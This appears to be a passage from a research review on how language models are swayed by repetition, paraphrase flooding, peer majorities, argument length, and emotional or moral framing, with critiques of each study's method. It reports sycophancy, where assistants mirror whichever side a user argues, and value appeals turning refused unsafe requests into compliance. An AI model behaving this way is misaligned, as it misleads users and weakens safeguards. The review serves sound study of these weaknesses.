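GPT-4o was among those under 1.5%, although in DuET-PD it abandoned half of its right exam answers after three messages. This is probably because the exam questions were harder for it. It got only 56% of them right to begin with, and some of those answers were probably right by chance, whereas the Arizona prompts included easy subjects such as the colour of cheese. The Arizona results fit this explanation, since obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. The exam format also obliged GPT-4o to pick an option, while the Arizona models could reply freely.

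In some conversations a model switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so checking only one turn could have given either answer. Repetition may not be the only reason GPT-3.5's errors rose, because a long conversation on any topic can make a model less reliable. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed conversations that spent most of the 50 turns on something else.

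Another experiment replaced plain repetition with 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults, and repeated the false statement at intervals. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, the highest rate of any model. But DeepSeek-R1 often answered sarcastically, and the people who classified the replies agreed least about its replies. According to the university's own announcement, University of Arizona News' *Study*, sarcasm was the main reason for the high figure. The figure is therefore poor evidence that forceful argument persuades.

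Rodriguez and colleagues also showed models their own false replies in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them, so these models could recognise the errors once the pressure was gone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors. All seven models are now old, and the numbers of errors were small and varied widely between models.

### Copies against a more credible source

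A cleaner way to study repetition is to add one copy and change nothing else. *Whose Facts Win?* did this with 13 open-weight models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. The researchers invented the people, buildings and events, so the models had no stored knowledge of them. A model read two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose one of the two values. The researchers ran every pair in both orders.

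When each table appeared once, models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social-media users. The researchers then strengthened the social-media side in three ways and measured how many percentage points this moved the models towards it.

| Change on the social-media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same account's table appears twice | 30.0 |
| A second account posts an identical table | 33.9 |
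| A second account's name stands above the one table | 6.2 |

An extra copy of the table from the same social-media account should have made no difference, but it led every model to prefer that account's answer to the government's. A second account might be a second source, so some movement towards its answer is reasonable. But the models still preferred the government's answer when the prompt named a second account without repeating the table. Repeating the text had about five times as much effect as saying that another account agreed with it.

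The researchers also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and to ignore simple repetition. This reduced the bias, but in most cases didn't restore the original order of preference. Further training worked better. When they trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility, the effect of repetition in contests between government and social media sources fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

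These figures are close to the worst case, because the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, about facts on which they had no other information. Repetition should have less influence on answers about well-known facts, as it did for most of the Arizona models.

### Paraphrases and distinct evidence

Identical tables are easy to filter out before a model reads them. Paraphrases are harder to detect, and a persuader can produce any number of them. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared paraphrases with distinct documents from the web. The collection covers 1,635 controversial yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. In the main comparison, on 200 of these questions, a model first answered from its own knowledge and then read up to ten documents opposing its answer, which were either distinct documents or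 paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Changed its answer, distinct documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading many paraphrases of one document. Since the wording differed each time, a preference for exactly repeated text can't fully explain this. It took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change an answer, though. When Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer, the change took an average of 1.3 distinct documents or 1.7 paraphrases, and distinct documents were more effective when the prompt contained only one or two documents.

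Repetition can't explain that early advantage, because a single document can't repeat anything. The advantage must come from chance, the choice of document or the rewriting, all of which could also have affected the later results. Another model wrote the paraphrases, which may be clearer than paragraphs taken from web pages. The collection also holds fewer than five documents per side for the average question, so the distinct evidence may have run out before the paraphrases did. Naphade's results are good evidence that models fail to discount paraphrases, but weaker evidence that paraphrases are more persuasive than independent support.

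When models started with one document on each side, they changed their answers less often, and paraphrases lost force faster than distinct documents. Only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently, and with smaller models paraphrases still did better in some cases. Flooding the context with versions of one argument is therefore likely to work best when nobody presents the other side.

Asking the model what persuaded it is unlikely to reveal the flooding. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. It named the correct document on 26% of questions.

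Naphade's models had to infer that the paraphrases shared an origin, whereas Huang and colleagues stated for every report whether it passed on an earlier observation or introduced a new one. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on artificial problems for which they could calculate the right probability. After training on those probabilities alone, the models' estimates still drifted by an average of 1.0 and 1.1 logits over eight reports that only passed on old information, when they should not have moved at all. An upward drift of that size would turn a 70% estimate into about 87%.

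They then added a penalty for changing the estimate after a copy, and for responding to the same new evidence differently depending on how many copies had come before it. The drift fell to about 0.1 logits in both models. Their errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% and 44%, so the models hadn't simply learned to ignore new reports. However, web pages and users rarely give the source of a claim, so a deployed model would first have to identify it.

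### How many voices

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model answered questions after reading the opinions and explanations of five others. The researchers instructed between zero and five of these peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions came from tests of social bias, academic knowledge and the choice of software tools.

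Most models' accuracy held up against one or two opponents but collapsed against three or more. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% against five. Ko and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer.

The sharp drop at three would make sense if the peers were independent, each was right 70% of the time and the receiver had no view of its own. An answer with three peers for it and two against would then have a 70% chance of being right, because two votes on each side cancel and leave one in favour. If one supporter changed sides, the chance would fall to 30%, so a receiver that counted votes would switch with the majority. The receiver's mistake is to treat the votes as independent, when all the peers ran on the same model, and to give up an answer it could support by itself.

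The effect of opponents on the social-bias questions also depended on whether the accompanying passage contained the answer. When it did, accuracy began to fall after a single opponent, but declined more gradually than when the passage left the answer open. In the open case, the models resisted a minority of opponents but quickly changed their answers beyond that point.

Each new opponent also replaced a peer that was trying to answer correctly and added another explanation for a wrong answer, so the number of opponents, the number of allies and the amount of misleading text all changed together. The social-media experiment suggests that the text could have the larger effect, because adding a second name alone made little difference there. Putting five names above one explanation, or five explanations under one name, would show how much the names and the explanations each contribute.

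### Length without new content

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how people and eight models judge replies to online posts. For both, reply length was the strongest positive predictor of persuasion. A one-step increase on the study's length scale multiplied the odds of persuasion by 1.36 for the models and 1.46 for people, enough to raise an even chance to 58% or 59%. Replies to longer posts were less likely to be judged persuasive, particularly by the models. These are correlations, and the people who wrote long replies may also have had more to say.

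Ko and colleagues varied length directly by having a single opponent argue for a wrong answer in one, three or five sentences, or in one or three paragraphs. The receiver's accuracy fell as the argument got longer. Here, too, three paragraphs can include reasons that don't fit in one sentence, so the result may reflect content as much as length.

A control in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) separates the two more clearly. The main experiment tested whether misleading text could persuade a model to reject what an image shows. The control instead added neutral paragraphs of similar length to each round of the conversation, and the accuracy of GPT-4o and a small Qwen model stayed close to 100% throughout. A single persuasive paragraph in the opening round lowered accuracy much more than the neutral paragraphs did.

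But padding in an argument differs somewhat from neutral text, which supports no answer. In Hao and colleagues' test, padding an argument made GPT-4o more likely to adopt a wrong answer, but not DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Padding may therefore make some models treat a claim as better supported. Longer messages don't always persuade better, though. In DuET-PD, the open models switched at least as often after one sentence alone as after the same sentence followed by an appeal.

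None of these experiments varies the number of words while keeping the reasons the same. A tester could do this with three versions of an argument: one reason in 50 words, the same reason in 150 words, and three different reasons in 150 words. A model that responds to reasons rather than length should be persuaded equally by the first two and more by the third, provided the added reasons are good.

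## Moral, emotional and value framing

Repeating or padding a claim adds no reason to accept it. Appeals to values and emotions are harder to classify, because the same words can be a good reason on one question and irrelevant on another. For example, "That would be unfair" is a reason to reject a policy but not a measurement.

### Reframing an argument

Reframing an argument means supporting the same conclusion with the same facts but a different value. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its night bus. The bus takes 40 hospital cleaners home, and without it they would have to walk. Day workers would keep their own bus. Here are two arguments for keeping the night bus:

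> **Fairness:** Day workers get a bus home. It would be unfair to make the cleaners walk because they work at night.

> **Loyalty:** The cleaners work for our hospital. We should stand by our own people and not make them walk home at night.

A version about harm might warn that someone could attack the cleaners on the way. But that adds a claim about danger. If this version were more persuasive, a tester couldn't tell whether the receiver had responded to the value or to the new claim, and few experiments avoid this problem.

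*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reviews studies which found that appeals to values persuade people especially well when they match the listener's own values. A listener may therefore accept an argument based on fairness but reject an equally well-reasoned one based on loyalty.

### When a value or an emotion is relevant

Deciding whether the town should keep the bus requires a premise about what matters as well as facts. The fairness argument supplies such a premise, so a receiver that changes its answer may be responding to a good reason. Fairness has no bearing on how many people use the bus, and a receiver that raised its estimate out of sympathy would be making a mistake. Many disputes involve both kinds of question. In this one, fairness can help to decide whether to keep the bus, but whether the cleaners would really have to walk is a factual question.

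Emotions can also be relevant to an argument. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) draw on philosophy for four criteria that make an emotional appeal better justified: the known circumstances support the conclusion, the emotion suits the situation, its strength is proportionate to the evidence, and social norms allow it. For example, fear of a terrorist attack is reasonable if it is based on intelligence reports, but jealousy based on a hunch is not.

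Criminal trials can mix relevant and irrelevant emotions. A defendant's fear at the time can bear on a claim of self-defence, but remorse afterwards matters little to whether the act was a crime. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political outlooks in 500 invented cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement left 68–86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, and made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. The effects were small, at most about 0.6 points on a severity scale from 0 to 15.

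These statements combined emotion with explanations and excuses, so the effect wasn't due to emotion alone. Wu therefore also compared statements using an expert's ratings of their emotional power. More emotional statements led to milder verdicts from a modest majority of models and harsher ones from some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse helped defendants with some models and hurt them with others, whose jurors sometimes treated it as an admission of guilt. A match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background had a stronger and more consistent effect than emotional power or remorse, although it has no bearing on guilt.

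### Emotional appeals on factual questions

On a factual question, a tester can be fairly confident that an emotional appeal is irrelevant. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Each of four models wrote a persuasive message and then received its own message. The researchers told the persuader to use one of 11 techniques or named none. The table shows how often the receiver accepted the false claim, in per cent. The figures for GPT-4o are calculated from its results on four groups of subjects.

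| Technique | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 19.0 |
| Appeal to future feelings | 25.9 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 18.9 |
| Favourable framing | 35.8 | 39.8 | 73.1 | 22.6 |
| Flattery | 20.8 | 34.1 | 65.5 | 7.5 |
| Scarcity | 41.6 | 46.1 | 69.3 | 22.6 |
| Easy, fluent wording | 40.8 | 53.2 | 76.1 | 30.2 |

The appeal to future feelings made almost no difference, as it should on such questions, and flattery backfired in all four models. Fluent wording was more persuasive than an unspecified technique for every model and every group of subjects, but it was the most effective of the 11 techniques in only seven of the 16 combinations of model and subject group, four of them with GPT-4o. Each model wrote the messages it then read, so a technique could also fail because the model wrote it badly.

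Ju and colleagues conclude that persuaders should choose their technique to suit the claim. To teach the three smaller models to do this, they trained them on their own successful and failed messages. With no technique specified, the success rate rose by only 1.3 points in Llama and 1.6 in Falcon, and fell by 3.6 in Qwen. Matching the technique to the claim may therefore matter less than the differences between subjects suggest, or the models may not have learned to do it well.

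*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), by Huang, Kwak and An, tested a larger set of framings. Six models answered yes/no questions about general facts, medicine and whether a social media post was hateful. They then faced up to four rounds of persuasion towards the wrong answer, followed by a final check. The persuasion relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. One emotional message, meant to show that cradle cap doesn't make a baby's hair fall out, appealed to the relief of knowing that the hair was safe, which is not evidence about hair loss.

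The researchers averaged their main results over the four kinds of appeal, so the results don't show whether emotion worked better than logic. They do show the effects of changing the wording or the receiver's instructions. Telling GPT-4o mini that it had low self-esteem reduced the share of answers it kept under persuasion by an average of 19 points. The same instruction made Mistral 7B more resistant on all three sets of questions, and none of the changes weakened all six models.

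Polite wording made persuasion less successful in every model on the questions about hateful posts. In Mistral 7B, the share of answers that persuasion failed to change rose from 45.5% to 74.1%. However, another model had rewritten the original messages to make them polite, and the rewriting itself may have weakened them. Rewriting the messages to include statistics also made persuasion less successful in five of the six models.

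Models may also respond less to emotion than people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, models judging replies to online posts gave less weight to emotional appeals, and more to signs of credibility, than the people who wrote the posts did. Words such as "we" and "our", which appeal to a shared identity, made the models less likely to count a reply as persuasive but had no reliable effect on people. However, only about 1% of the replies, roughly 60, relied on emotion alone.

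The models agreed with people about equally often on questions of fact, value and policy. But agreement was only slight overall, so it had little room to vary between the three.

### Moral dilemmas

An early study suggested that models change their answers to moral questions mainly when the choice is close. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) had eight models try to change each other's choices in 100 ambiguous dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choices in almost half of these, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the probability that Haiku would choose a given action moved by an average of 49 percentage points in the ambiguous dilemmas but only 6 in clear-cut ones.

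That difference is reasonable, since a good argument should have more influence on a close decision. Some of it may be noise, because the measure counted changes in either direction, and answers to ambiguous questions probably vary more even without persuasion. The persuaders chose their own arguments, so the experiment didn't compare framings.

Separately, the researchers told three models to adopt a moral theory and then gave them a questionnaire about values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The theories were utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences), deontology (which judges them by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which focuses on character). Mistral 7B scored lowest under utilitarianism and highest under virtue ethics, and GPT-4o's scores also changed considerably. Claude 3 Haiku's scores hardly changed, although it had been the easiest of the eight models to persuade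 in conversation. How much a model's answers change when it is told to adopt a theory is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to arguments.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied how a story was told while keeping its moral conflict the same. The 2,939 stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after small edits but changed when the story was told from a different point of view. Narrators' attempts to justify themselves often led the models to blame them more.

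Narrators also received more blame when they admitted to a pattern of such behaviour. But that admission is arguably new evidence about the narrator, so a model that responds to it may be reasoning well. Changing the point of view is a cleaner test of framing, provided that it doesn't add or remove relevant details.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that arguments reframed around consequences were more likely to sway models whose reasoning had drifted between ethical theories than models that had stuck to one. This kind of attack showed the clearest difference of the several compared, but the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.024), so the difference may be partly due to chance.

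### Plain arguments on disputed questions

Arguments without emotional language can change a model's position on a disputed question. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), Cisneros-Velarde had five models answer 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, with and without one-sentence arguments that all supported the same side of the question. The 132 arguments were impersonal and contained no rhetorical devices.

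The experiment varied how the models had to answer and how they saw the arguments, rather than comparing values. The models answered with either "yes" or "no" in some cases and "I agree" or "I disagree" in others. The arguments appeared either as a block of text or as a dialogue in which the model had supposedly already accepted each one. When the question was direct, between 3% and 53% of the answers switched to the side the arguments supported, depending on the model and the format. When the prompt stated the view and asked the model to confirm it with "yes" or "no", none switched, because the models nearly always declined to take a side.

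The dialogue format generally worked better with "I agree" or "I disagree", perhaps because a model that has apparently accepted every argument seems committed to the conclusion. But the block format worked better in three of the ten comparisons. With only 30 questions, each accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Cisneros-Velarde also replaced the arguments with others written for a different question. In Llama-3.3-70B, this eliminated the effect of the block format on direct questions, so the relevance of an argument mattered, as it did in the factual tests by Wan and colleagues and by Kawada and Kellis. Cisneros-Velarde takes this as evidence that sycophancy doesn't explain the effect, but the replacement arguments also removed any hint of which side the user favoured. A bare statement of the user's opinion would have been a better comparison.

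### What models say and what they do

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* comes closest to a direct test of value appeals. Four models answered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to comply with a potentially unsafe request. Each then talked with another model for up to ten rounds, either debating freely or facing a persuader that had to use relevant facts, values, social norms, empathy or endorsements from high-status people.

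The first number in each table cell is the percentage of answers that changed. The second is how far the model moved away from its original view on a separate 100-point agreement scale.

| Technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free debate | 54.7 / 29.2 | 24.9 / 19.1 | 24.4 / 13.4 | 44.4 / 18.0 |
| Relevant facts | 72.7 / 29.4 | 27.2 / 19.6 | 24.4 / 8.6 | 37.8 / 18.8 |
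| Values | 60.8 / 35.6 | 22.8 / 14.4 | 22.8 / 11.1 | 41.7 / 21.5 |
| Social norms | 62.9 / 32.7 | 22.4 / 16.0 | 23.9 / 12.6 | 41.1 / 22.8 |
| Empathy | 65.7 / 27.0 | 29.3 / 14.8 | 24.4 / 12.2 | 38.3 / 16.7 |
| High-status endorsement | 64.4 / 31.4 | 15.1 / 13.5 | 24.4 / 12.8 | 42.2 / 25.4 |

No technique was best for every model, and the ranking within one model depended on the measure. For GPT-5, facts changed the most answers, but values moved its answers furthest on the agreement scale. Facts changed more answers than values did in three of the four models, while values moved agreement further in three of the four.

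The choice of technique had a statistically detectable effect on the stated answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but not on their actions. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the models tasks in which each action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Claude's actions changed in 37–44% of cases, and its stated answers in 15–29%. Both models' stated answers changed mostly early in the conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on.

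The table also combines two kinds of change. Changing sides on a moral dilemma may be reasonable, but a change on an unsafe request can mean that the model now agrees to something it had rightly refused. In that case, the value appeal may have caused a safety failure.

Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. Six models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading long texts by political and historical figures. Between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their stated answers changed, mostly towards the politics of the text. Actions changed in 9–26% of cases. When the models did their own web research instead, fewer stated answers changed (1.7–10.8%), perhaps because their research notes contained only short excerpts and summaries.

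Blanking out up to 200 sentences in a book that were closely related to the survey topics did not consistently reduce the book's effect on answers from Grok 4 or DeepSeek V3.1. A book's general outlook may therefore influence a model's answers on subjects the book hardly discusses. But the researchers chose the sentences by their similarity to the survey topics, so they could have missed arguments that applied to a topic without mentioning it.

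### Judging quality without an agreed answer

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer, without giving any reasons. On factual questions, this corrected an average of 40.2% of wrong answers and turned 31.8% of right answers wrong. On moral questions, the rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions, but these rates are hard to interpret when people don't agree on the right answer.

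But the moral questions had two options, and before any pressure the models chose the one the benchmark labelled correct only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If the models' choices are unrelated to the labels, we would expect them to give up "right" and "wrong" answers at equal rates, whatever their moral judgement. The result does show that the models often gave in to an unsupported opinion, even when they had been very confident in their first answer.

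Another option is to ask people how good the arguments are. Chen and Eger collected ratings of emotional appeals in 1,176 combinations of an argument and its context, based on parliamentary debates and Wikipedia. Raters agreed only weakly, with average correlations of about 0.29 to 0.39 on the rating scales, even though the researchers had kept only the three most consistent of five raters. The overall rating depended most on whether the appeal was socially acceptable and in proportion to the evidence. It depended least on logical support, partly because most contexts supported the argument, so this rating varied little.

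The raters didn't object to strong emotion in itself. When two arguments had the same context, the more emotional one received a lower rating in only 20.7% of pairs. Models can't yet replace these raters. GPT-5.4-mini's overall ratings correlated with the human consensus at 0.31 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at 0.35. A good judge should match the consensus more closely than individual raters match each other, because a consensus is less noisy than one person's opinion. These correlations seem only similar to the agreement between individual raters.

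People can agree more easily on an argument's parts than on its conclusion. Raters can check whether the facts are true, whether the value invoked is relevant to the question, and whether the conclusion follows for someone who accepts that value. They can also ask whether the arguer would apply the same principle if it favoured the other side. Someone who thinks loyalty is a poor basis for transport policy can still judge whether the loyalty argument for the night bus is well constructed.

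A tester can then compare good and flawed arguments for the same conclusion without knowing whether the conclusion is correct. A flawed version of the fairness argument might be that fairness matters and the cleaners have always had a night bus, so the town should keep it. This mentions fairness but doesn't compare how the town treats different workers. If the receiver moves further towards keeping the bus after the good version than after the flawed one, it is responding to more than the word "fairness".

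The tester should do the same with arguments for closing the bus, because the receiver may already favour one side. Suppose good arguments for keeping the bus move the receiver 15 points further than flawed ones, but good arguments for closing it move the receiver only 2 points further. Either the receiver responds less to the quality of arguments against the side it favours, or the arguments for closing the bus differ less in quality. Raters from both sides of the dispute can help rule out the second explanation by checking that each pair has about the same gap in quality.

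## Why the same argument moves one model and not another

Some models are much easier to persuade than others. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exam questions and challenged each right answer with a short argument for a wrong one. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. When the models also read each other's arguments, 76.7% of the variation in these rates was explained by which model read the argument and 12.0% by which model wrote it. Because every argument supported a wrong answer, a low rate could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

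### Receivers differ more than persuaders

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two roles using seven open-weight models and three tasks. The models judged whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no, and whether a comment was sarcastic. Each model labelled every text ten times and explained its choices. Where two models disagreed, the receiver reread its own label and explanation alongside the other model's, and chose again. Its shift was the increase in how often it chose the other model's label, so a receiver that went from two times in ten to nine in ten had a shift of 0.7.

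Among the four largest models, average shifts varied more with the receiver (standard deviation 0.19) than with the persuader (0.10). Each standard deviation comes from only twelve averages, one per model and task, so the ratio between them is rough. On sarcasm, for example, the average shift was 0.89 when Gemma 3 27B was the receiver and 0.28 when GPT-OSS-20B was. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found a similar pattern when models tried to talk each other out of right answers. Weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuader's ability made little difference.

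Models differ in how easily they are persuaded partly because they use their own earlier answers differently. On sarcasm, messages from Llama-3.3-70B moved Qwen2.5-72B by only 0.13, and sometimes made it more certain of its original label. The shift rose to 0.76 when Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's earlier label and explanation from the prompt, and to 0.53 when they kept the labels but removed both models' explanations. Qwen's resistance therefore depended on seeing its earlier explanation. Llama, reading Qwen's messages, moved by 0.53 whether or not it could see its own earlier answer.

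Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar contrast when they told each model that it had written the opposing argument itself in an earlier session. This raised the share of abandoned answers by 18.7 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B but by only 0.9 in Gemma-4-26B. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten raised the share by 10.5 points in Qwen3.5-4B and lowered it by 3.8 points in GPT-5.1, though that drop could be due to chance.

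It still matters which model wrote the argument. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers of Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, so that each model saw its own label and explanation presented as the other's. Each model gave more weight to GPT-OSS-20B's answers, whether they were presented as its own or the other's. GPT-OSS-20B's explanations averaged 23 words. Llama's averaged 7, and many stated a label without giving a reason. The models may have responded to the better reasons or to the greater length.

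### Thirteen assistants and a simulated user

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* examined longer conversations on 38 topics. Most were contested, such as abortion and a wealth tax, but some were scientific, such as vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided, and talked with each of 13 assistants for five turns in Brazilian Portuguese. The user pressed the assistant for its opinion in direct conversations, and debated the topic without ever asking for an opinion in indirect ones.

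Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then classified the assistant's last reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. An assistant counted as mirroring the user on a topic if it agreed with the supporter and disagreed with the opponent. The table shows the percentage of topics on which this happened.

| Assistant | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6 | 23.7 |
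| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0 | 78.9 |

The paper describes mirroring as two to three times as common in debate, but the median rose by a factor of only 1.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were the only assistants whose rate at least doubled.

Users with a view argued for it in both the direct conversations and the debates, so the comparison is not between questions and arguments. The two differed in whether users asked for the assistant's opinion and in how Qwen3.5-397B classified the reply. In debates, Qwen3.5-397B looked for concessions, so an assistant that granted a user's good points without giving its own view could count as agreeing. Some of the rise may therefore come from the scoring.

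A turn-by-turn analysis of 300 conversations suggests that direct conversations and debates ended up closer together than the medians imply. The share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the last in direct conversations, and from 41% to 78% in debates. These shares include replies from assistants that agreed with the user for their own reasons.

An assistant that sides with both the supporter and the opponent of a claim can't be relied on to tell which case is better. On a wealth tax, both users may have argued well, so it is hard to say which reply was the mistake. There is less doubt about vaccines, climate change and evolution, but several assistants that had held firm on these topics under direct questioning took the user's side in debate, whichever side that was.

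### Does a starting opinion make skill matter?

The same study then tested whether a stronger persuader would do better. In 55 combinations of assistant and topic, the assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user, and the researchers had three models argue each side. In another 200, the assistant had favoured a side, and the same three models argued for the other. The table shows how often the assistant ended up on the persuader's side, in per cent.

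| Persuader | Assistant was neutral | Assistant held a view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 59.3 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3 | 58.6 |

The gap between the strongest and weakest persuader was 6.3 points against neutral assistants and 12.4 points against assistants that already held a view. The researchers conclude that the quality of an argument matters only when the argument has to overcome an existing position.

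The numbers are too uncertain to support that. If we treat the conversations as independent, the two gaps differ by 6 points with a standard error of about 7, so they could easily be the same size. The gap for neutral assistants could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 17 points. Persuaders also had less room to improve against neutral assistants, because even the weakest one usually succeeded. Comparing odds partly corrects for this. Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.5 times Sabiazinho-4's against neutral assistants and 1.7 times against the others, which is almost the same advantage.

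The two groups also contained different mixtures of assistants and topics. Much of Opus 4.6's advantage against held views came from assistants that changed sides easily. Mistral Large 3 changed sides in 94% of its conversations with Opus 4.6 and 61% of those with Haiku 4.5. Three assistants, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, changed sides in only 6–27% of conversations, whichever model argued with them.

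A more serious problem is that nobody rated the arguments, so the persuader's capability is used as a proxy for their quality. A capable model may also write at greater length, adapt better to replies or press harder, and such things can matter a lot. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, adding a persuader's written reasoning to its message raised its success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%. Adding random tokens of the same length raised it to 61.6%, and adding a repeated conclusion raised it to 70.9%. To test whether quality matters only when an assistant already holds an opposing view, researchers would have to give the same assistants rated arguments of equal length, on topics where they start neutral and topics where they don't.

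All three persuaders did 13 to 22 points worse when the assistant already held an opposing view than when it started out neutral. Some of this gap is expected, because moving an assistant from disagreement to agreement is a larger change than moving it from neutrality.

A prompt can also give a model its starting opinion. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave models written beliefs about cases in professional ethics and told them how open-minded to be, from 1 to 5. Models told to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often, both towards the argument that had won an earlier debate and towards the one that had lost. The instruction therefore seems to have made them easier to persuade regardless of which argument was better.

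Models prompted to be equally open-minded still differed in how often they changed their beliefs. Bilgin and colleagues prompted each model to hold a strong belief with the highest level of open-mindedness, then had it debate one opponent. Phi-4 changed its belief in 35% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 15% and GPT-4o mini in none.

### Simulated users and real ones

The user in the 13-assistant study was a language model that had been told the purpose of the test. It could argue fluently and persistently for either side, whereas real people make weaker points, change the subject and give up. Real people also know things about their own lives that a simulated user has to invent. The success rates therefore describe how assistants respond to a persistent and articulate opponent, and may be higher than ordinary users would achieve.

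The choice of simulated user made a modest difference. Eight models played the user in the same 300 settings, and pairs of them led to the same verdict 73% of the time on average. Even two runs with Opus 4.6 as the user agreed only 79% of the time. But all eight were language models, so this doesn't show that a person would get similar results.

Other one-sided tests also use stand-ins for people. Models wrote the arguments in *Who Flips?*, and Tan and colleagues simulated the user in DuET-PD. This matters less for the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, which study how models influence each other.

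### Prior support, source and competence

Kawada and Kellis describe how a model combines what it already thinks with a suggested answer. Their rule extends the earlier formula for a rational receiver that starts out favouring X and hears a source suggest Y:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y)}{P(X)}\ \text{(after)} = k\,\ln\frac{P(Y)}{P(X)}\ \text{(before)} + t$$

Here *t* is the push from the message, and *k* is the weight the receiver gives to its earlier odds. A receiver that follows Bayes' rule has *k* = 1. In nine models working on arithmetic, *k* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave too little weight to their earlier odds.

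This can change the receiver's answer. In the earlier example, a receiver that was 90% sure of X kept its answer after an 80%-accurate source chose Y, because the chance of Y rose only to 31%. With *k* = 0.4 and the same source, the chance of Y rises to 62% and the receiver switches to Y.

Since *k* is positive, a wrong suggestion is still more persuasive if the receiver already finds it plausible. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared it with other wrong numbers equally far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its usual mistake 65.4% of the time and the other numbers 6.4% of the time. A test that uses arbitrary wrong answers can therefore underestimate the risk that a model will accept errors from another system that makes the same mistakes.

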